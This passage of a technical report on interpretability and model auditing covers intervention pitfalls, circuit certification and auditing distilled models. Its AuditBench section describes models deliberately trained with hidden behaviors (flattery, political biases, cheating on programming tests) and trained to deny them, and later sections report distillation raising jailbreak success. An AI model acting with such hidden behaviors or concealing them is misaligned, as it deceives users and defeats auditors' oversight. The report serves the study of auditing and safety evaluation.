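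Conclusions about a group of neurons can depend on how researchers intervene. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions.

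When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. A typical neuron in the group had an activity of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 from question to question. The rest of the model relies on this nearly constant signal, much as it would on a bias. Zeroing the neurons removes the signal, which might make them seem to hold knowledge about capitals, but it gives no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

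A second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). When Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model came to prefer "Simba". Because there were only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets.

| Model | Questions whose answer changed | Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | Changed questions with two non-overlapping subsets that work |
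|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets were common when the model only slightly favored the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it strongly favored it (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense, because many different small changes can switch the answer when the model is already close to changing it. Part of the effect is also general disruption, since copying activity from an unrelated two-step question weakened the right answer too.

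### Interventions that create a false signal

A network may spread information across many units, so researchers often apply an alignment map before intervening. This reversible function re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, where one coordinate might stand for one variable of the algorithm. Researchers usually train the map to maximize interchange accuracy.

The test becomes meaningless if the map can be any reversible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, such a map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. In experiments on choosing between names, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

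Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Suppose this unit's activity, g, is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. Another unit, with activity n, controls the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For any singular subject, n is −1.

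Suppose an alignment map uses the coordinates g + n and g − n. We run the model on "The man next to the counter" and replace g + n with its value for "The woman next to the counter". The sum changes from −3 to 1 while the difference stays at −1, so n becomes 1 and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but the model never uses g in normal operation. The researchers call this a parasite feature, and they found such features in real language models by training linear maps on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

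### Recording only some of the neurons

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most brain circuits. They often train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings and then study that network instead. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, using artificial teachers whose mechanisms they knew.

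A recurrent network can remember a number in at least two ways. It may have a line attractor, which is a line of states where its activity can come to rest, with each point standing for a different number. Or it may pass activity along a chain of patterns, so that the memory lasts until the activity reaches the end. When the researchers fitted a student network to some of the neurons in a network that used a chain, the student reproduced the recorded activity but appeared to have a line attractor.

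They measured this with a score that compares how slowly the student's two most persistent patterns fade. The score was 6.13, meaning one pattern lasted about 70 times as long as the other. A student of a teacher with a real line attractor scored 6.67, so the score barely differed between the two mechanisms.

The mistake arises because unrecorded neurons send input to the recorded ones. Suppose a recorded neuron keeps 90% of its activity at each step and also receives input from a hidden neuron, which fades at the same rate and is driven only by noise. A student that models only the recorded neuron can account for the hidden input only as memory. The best fit has the neuron keeping 99.4% of its activity at each step, so the activity would take about 125 steps to halve, when it really takes fewer than seven without input. The student still predicts about 99% of the variation in the next step.

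Qian and colleagues proved that linear students can't overestimate persistence in this way if the teacher's activity patterns grow or fade without feeding into one another. That condition is hard to check from a partial recording. An auditor with white-box access can avoid the problem by recording every unit, but a student trained to match only some of its teacher's activations could still have the wrong mechanism.

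### Gradients depend on how the weights are written

Researchers also commonly explain a network by calculating gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the output or the loss. They often treat components with large gradients as important, but gradients can differ between networks that compute the same function. In A′, for instance, the gradients for the doubled hidden unit's incoming weights are half as large as in A.

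Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how one of attention's symmetries affects gradient-based rankings of attention heads. Multiplying a head's query matrix by a number and dividing its key matrix by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, but it divides the query gradients by that number and multiplies the key gradients by it. Kim proved that such rescaling can put the heads in any order, as long as their gradients aren't zero. In 66 tests on trained models, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling.

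In the most extreme case, Kim took two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two sets removed differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 94.8% of the time and the other 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function the network computes, so they avoid this problem but can't be used to distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function. Kim's remedies include measuring the effect of removing each head and balancing the sizes of the paired matrices before calculating gradients. In every test, these gave the same decision for both versions of a model.

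### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a model. On this view, some of the ambiguity is harmless. Two relabeled formulas for XOR predict the same result for every intervention, so either will do. They compare such cases to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If the goal is to make a model say "Simba", any group of neurons that reliably makes it do so is good enough.

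A similar argument came up after Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found this way can still predict and control behavior. That defense is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help an auditor who asks whether a model uses gender to make a decision, because a parasite feature can pass the intervention test even when the model doesn't use gender.

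Others want a stricter form of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) requires an algorithm and a network to behave the same way under counterfactual interventions, given a stated matching of their parts. In the constructive version, each variable of the algorithm has a separate group of units, and interventions replace whole groups. This removes the parasite feature in the example. If we replace both g and n with their values for the woman, n is still −1 and the model still writes "is". Méloux and colleagues add that a strict account should justify leaving out the remaining units, which would rule out circuits that work only when the rest of the model is inactive.

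*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how much freedom this leaves. We can reversibly re-express the activity within each group and reorder the units, and every explanation built on those groups survives if we keep track of which units belong to which group. But mixing the groups can destroy an explanation. Suppose two units in different groups hold the binary values x₁ and x₂, and we replace x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the second unit's value into the first, so the intervention no longer involves only one unit.

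The strict approach therefore settles disputes about coordinates within a group, but researchers still have to find the right groups. It also permits relabeled formulas and descriptions at different levels of detail. If a model spreads each variable across overlapping sets of units, the constructive version may reject a correct explanation. Allowing rotations first would fix that but could let parasite features back in.

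A third proposal requires an explanation to pass several kinds of test, since each can expose a different mistake. Replacing activity with values from similar inputs exposes neurons that only supply a constant signal. Running two different-looking circuits on each other's inputs shows whether they do the same job, and repeating the search shows which edges are stable. The evaluation also has to keep only the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

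More than one explanation may still fit the evidence after further tests. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should therefore state the assumptions connecting their evidence to a particular mechanism, such as the assumption that an intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed some of them.

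## What can an audit of a distilled or imitated model establish?

An audit can establish claims about the behavior and mechanism of the model it tests, sometimes after only a few hundred experiments. Applying those claims to that model's student is much riskier, because students often lose properties of their teachers that ordinary test scores don't measure. Studying a student reveals nothing about the teacher's mechanism beyond what the teacher's outputs already reveal, unless the student also received some of the teacher's weights or activations.

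### The cost of establishing a claim

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model answers more than 99% of a certain type of question correctly. A model with exactly 99% accuracy would answer n randomly chosen questions without a mistake with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. If the model answers 299 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the auditor can accept the claim with at most a 5% risk of accepting it when it is false.

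He and colleagues extended this reasoning to claims about mechanism. An auditor can establish such a claim only if the experiments can distinguish the true mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. The number of trials depends on D*, the average information per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out:

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ).

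Here wₐ is the share of trials the auditor devotes to experiment a. Pₐ is the distribution of that experiment's results under the true mechanism, and P′ₐ is their distribution under an alternative θ′ that makes the claim false. Let α be the risk of error the auditor accepts. Then any method that is sure to eventually establish a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

In the question-answering example, each correct answer is 1/0.99 times as likely from a perfect model as from one that is right 99% of the time, so D* is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/0.01 = 300 trials.

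If D* is zero, more trials of the same kind don't help, and the auditor needs a different experiment. Some mechanism that makes the claim false would produce the same results, or results as close to them as we like. A method with a 5% risk of wrongly asserting the claim therefore can't assert it more than 5% of the time, even if it is true.

### Two systems with identical outputs

For the recurrent network and the loop-free chain from the start of the report, D* is zero if the auditor has only behavioral data. Each of the recurrent network's four units computes the parity of the other three but sometimes makes an error. The auditor sets the first unit and reads it again two steps later. By then the starting values of the other units have canceled out, and the output equals the input 57.8% of the time.

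In the chain, the second unit copies the first, and the third unit, which is the output, copies the second. Each copy is correct 69.7% of the time. The output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303², again 57.8%.

The outputs at this delay therefore can't reveal the loop. About 17 recordings of one interior unit are enough to detect it, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

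These two systems behave differently at other delays, so a wider behavioral test could also tell them apart. But He and colleagues proved that for any recurrent network of this type and any delay, some loop-free network gives the same outputs at that delay.

### Certifying circuits in language models

He and colleagues also audited seven language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as recalling a country's capital. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer, judged by the transplant test described earlier with a threshold of 90%. The researchers worked in four steps:

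1. Search all of the model's heads for small sets that seem to carry the answer.
2. Estimate how often transplants of the best sets succeed, and predict how many trials the claim will take.
3. Register the claim and the prediction.
4. Run transplants on new prompts until the evidence is strong enough.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The predicted range, designed to contain the number of interventions 80% of the time, did so in 89% of cases. The 220 certificates took about 340,000 interventions in total, not counting the search and the initial estimates, which took about 8 million more.

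The number of interventions needed to certify that a success rate is above a threshold depends mainly on how far above it the rate is. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, and certifying that this is above 90% typically took about 94,000 interventions in simulated audits. In a similar model whose best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time, it took 528. Near the threshold, halving the gap requires about four times as many interventions.

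To avoid this, many researchers estimate the success rate on a fixed set of prompts. He et al. found that this shortcut accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

Showing that certain heads suffice usually takes far less computation than showing that no smaller set does. The table gives both amounts for a model that recalls capitals and has 0.5 billion parameters and 336 heads.

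| Claim, at a threshold of 90% | Sets to rule out | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads suffices | None | 100 |
| No single head suffices | 336 | 800 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 56,280 | 114,148 |

One successful set proves the first claim, but the other two claims require ruling out every candidate. A pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule a pair out. The full search takes many interventions because there are so many pairs, and ruling out every set of three heads in this model would take more than 12 million.

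He and colleagues also certified, for five of the models, that refusing harmful requests depends on a single direction in the model's activity.

Each certificate covers one model, one source of prompts and one type of intervention. It accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but a transplant could still succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, as parasite features do.

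### Searching for hidden behaviors

For the same reason, it takes a lot of work to show that a model has no hidden behavior, since the auditor has to rule out a huge number of possibilities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an audit finds a hidden behavior that is present. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors when asked.

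An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added different tools to see which helped.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, using prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
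| Have the model write the user's messages, using prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's reply, using prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steer the model's activity toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools either translated the model's activity into labeled features, likely next words or written descriptions, or steered the model toward confessing. Whether white-box tools helped depended on the models' training. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

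The most effective tool also varied by behavior. In one type of model, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with labeled features, and 14 of 16 with written descriptions. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts in one model and 14 of 16 in another.

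The models' activity can contain useful evidence even when the white-box tools score low. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the labeled features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have used the same evidence better. The benchmark also covered only behavior, so it doesn't measure how useful white-box access is for claims about mechanism.

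Half of the models acquired their behavior through a form of distillation, training on conversations written by another model. These were harder to audit than models that learned from documents describing the behavior. With the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behavior and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit that detects hidden behaviors 58% of the time finds nothing, the probability that the model has one falls from 10% to 4.5%. If the detection rate is 22%, the probability only falls to 8%. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because the agent always submits ten guesses.

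### Auditing the teacher but deploying the student

Suppose a company audits a large model (the teacher), distills it into a smaller one (the student) and deploys only the student. The student started as a pretrained model from a different family, so it shares no weights with the teacher. The table shows which findings about the teacher the company can rely on for the student.

| Finding about the teacher | Does it apply to the student? | Fresh test for the student |
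|---|---|---|
| Its outputs on the tested inputs are acceptable | Only where the student's outputs match | Run the same tests and compare the individual answers |
| Its outputs on other inputs are acceptable | No | Sample inputs from the student's actual use, and add rare and hostile ones |
| A certain circuit does a task | No, though it may suggest where to look | Search for a circuit in the student and certify it on new prompts |
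| A probe detects a property | No, and the probe may not even fit the student's layers | Train a probe on the student or its base model, then check its accuracy and threshold on the student |
| Auditors found no hidden trait | No | Repeat the search on the student |

Outputs on tested inputs are the easiest to check, because the company can rerun its tests. But it should compare individual answers as well as total scores, since two models with the same score can fail on different inputs. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that evaluators of distilled models often wrongly assume that a student with its teacher's score has its teacher's abilities. Wang cites tests that changed the inputs to distilled code models in ways that should not have affected the models' behavior. These tests revealed behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores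 had missed. Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" listing what a student kept, what it lost and why the losses are acceptable.

On new inputs, a distilled student combines its teacher's behavior with its own. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, examined distilled reasoning models' answers to new test questions. For each sentence, they compared its probability under the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled student. Some sentences had a high probability under the teacher but a low one under the original student. Many others had similar probabilities under both, and distillation had made them more likely. These two groups made up more than 70% of sentences on average, and some of the rest were more probable under the original student than under the teacher. An audit of the teacher therefore covers only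 part of the distilled student's behavior.

Distillation can also weaken a student's existing safety training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train three student models that already refused most harmful requests. The training data contained only ordinary, harmless instructions, formatted either as plain text or as a chat with markers separating the speakers. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where compliance rose most.

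| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |

All three students got better at following ordinary instructions, so a company that tested only this ability would have seen an improvement. Inside the students, the chat format also shifted the direction of activity associated with refusal, and harmful and harmless requests became harder to tell apart. Training Gemma and Qwen on the same chats without a teacher increased compliance on these tests about as much, so distillation isn't the only cause.

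Distillation meant to make a student safer can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Attempts to bypass the teacher's safety training succeeded 3.1% of the time. After distillation, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 8.6% for a Qwen student and from 12.5% to 13.9% for a Llama student. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning skills but not the constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe. A bigger teacher may not solve the problem, because *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the safety gap between teacher and student isn't proportional to size or capability.

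In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) address losses of truthfulness and ethical judgment in students that otherwise perform well. They note that the distillation data are often unavailable after release, so an auditor may not know which inputs the student learned to match its teacher on. In distilled GPT-2 models, their repair method raised ethical judgment scores by 5% to 9% and truthfulness scores by 2% to 5%, and made the models at most 1.6% worse at predicting text. A repaired student has new weights, so it needs its own audit.

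Even models that differ only in their random seed can need different numbers of heads for the same task, so the company can't assume that the student has the teacher's circuit. If the student had inherited some of the teacher's layers, the teacher's circuit would be a good first guess. The method of He and colleagues allows guesses from any source, as long as the auditor counts only evidence collected after making the guess. Certifying a good guess might take only a few hundred interventions.

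A probe trained on the teacher can't be applied to a student whose layers have a different number of coordinates. A probe trained on the student's own base model is more promising. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to students that DeepSeek had made from those models. The probability that a probe scored a harmful request above a harmless one was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the base models and changed by at most 0.011 in the students.

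The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the students. The probes still worked because a linear probe's score depends only on activity along one direction, so movement perpendicular to that direction does not change it. The probes kept slightly more of the separation between the two groups than the angle alone would predict.

The alarm threshold was less reliable. On harmless requests that sounded harmful, the probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time in the base models and 38% to 68% of the time in the students. The company should therefore set a new threshold using labeled examples from the student. The company should also check that the probe still works, because all four students came from the same distillation recipe. In some of the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues distilled, probes could hardly detect properties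 that were easy to detect in the teacher.

The audit of the teacher may have missed a trait, and subliminal learning can pass traits to the student through data that seem unrelated to them. The student may also have traits from its own earlier training. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation focus on whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities and don't check whether other traits are transferred too. The company should test the student itself for hidden traits, using different system prompts and contexts, because some inherited traits appear only under certain prompts.

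### Studying the student in place of the teacher

Outside researchers often can inspect only a student trained on the teacher's outputs, because the teacher is a closed commercial model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports finding no current closed model that gives users its internal states or the probabilities of tokens that the users specify.

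Examining the student's internals doesn't make up for this. Suppose the teacher is either network B or network C from the start of the report, and all the training inputs lie in the unit square. B and C give the same outputs there, so the student's training is the same with either teacher. Anything the researcher measures inside the student, including its weights, therefore has the same distribution whichever network was the teacher, and D* is zero for any claim that is true of B and false of C. The same argument applies to any two teachers whose outputs match on the training inputs.

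The argument doesn't apply if the student started from the teacher's weights or was trained on its activations. A theorem may also show that the teacher's outputs determine part of the teacher's internals, such as its last layer up to a linear transformation. In that case, the evidence comes from the teacher's outputs, and the student is only a convenient way to analyze them.

A student is still useful for generating hypotheses to test on the teacher. For example, a researcher who finds that the student relies on one sentence of a passage to answer a question can delete that sentence from the teacher's input and see whether the teacher's answer changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how often explanations carry over from one model to another. It compared 11 Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, which were not teachers and students, on yes-or-no questions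 about short passages.

The researchers scored each pair of models by how much one model's results could explain the variation in the other's. A score of 1 means they explained all of it.

| What the researchers compared | Median score |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.72 |
| Effects of deleting each sentence | 0.45 |
| Effects of deleting single words | 0.17 |
| Attention to each part of the input (open models only) | 0.90 |
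| One model's attention with another's deletion effects | 0.002 |

The models agreed more about the answers than about which parts of the passage mattered. Some of this difference arises because the models usually agree on whether the answer is yes or no. Among questions with the same correct answer, the two scores were close. When the correct answer was yes, they were about 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for sentence deletions, and when it was no, they were about 0.41 and 0.43. The attention results give a clearer reason for caution, because models attended to similar parts of the input, but this was of almost no use in predicting which parts affected another model's answer.

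A stand-in model can still work well in some cases. On questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer, an open Qwen model identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing at random and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well a stand-in works for each type of claim. Their deletion test requires some of the closed model's output probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 models don't provide. It also measures only which inputs matter, so a student could pass it and still use a different circuit from its teacher.

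### When behavioral tests are enough

Many audit questions concern only what a model does. A hospital that wants to know whether a student gives correct medication doses in Spanish can test it on a random sample of 300 real questions. If all the answers are right, the hospital can be fairly confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1%, whatever the student's mechanism. It can repeat the test after every update, whereas auditors who rely on a circuit might have to find it again each time.

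Random testing works poorly for rare problems. If a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 0.3% chance of including such an input. Auditors therefore need to guess what might trigger the problem, and the most successful tools in AuditBench helped them do this. Evidence from inside the model can also suggest what to try, as the labeled features did for the bias against AI regulation.

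Other questions sound behavioral but are about mechanism. A bank can test whether changing an applicant's gender changes a student model's decision on a sample of loan applications. But to support a claim that no part of the model's calculation uses gender, the bank has to look inside the student it deploys.
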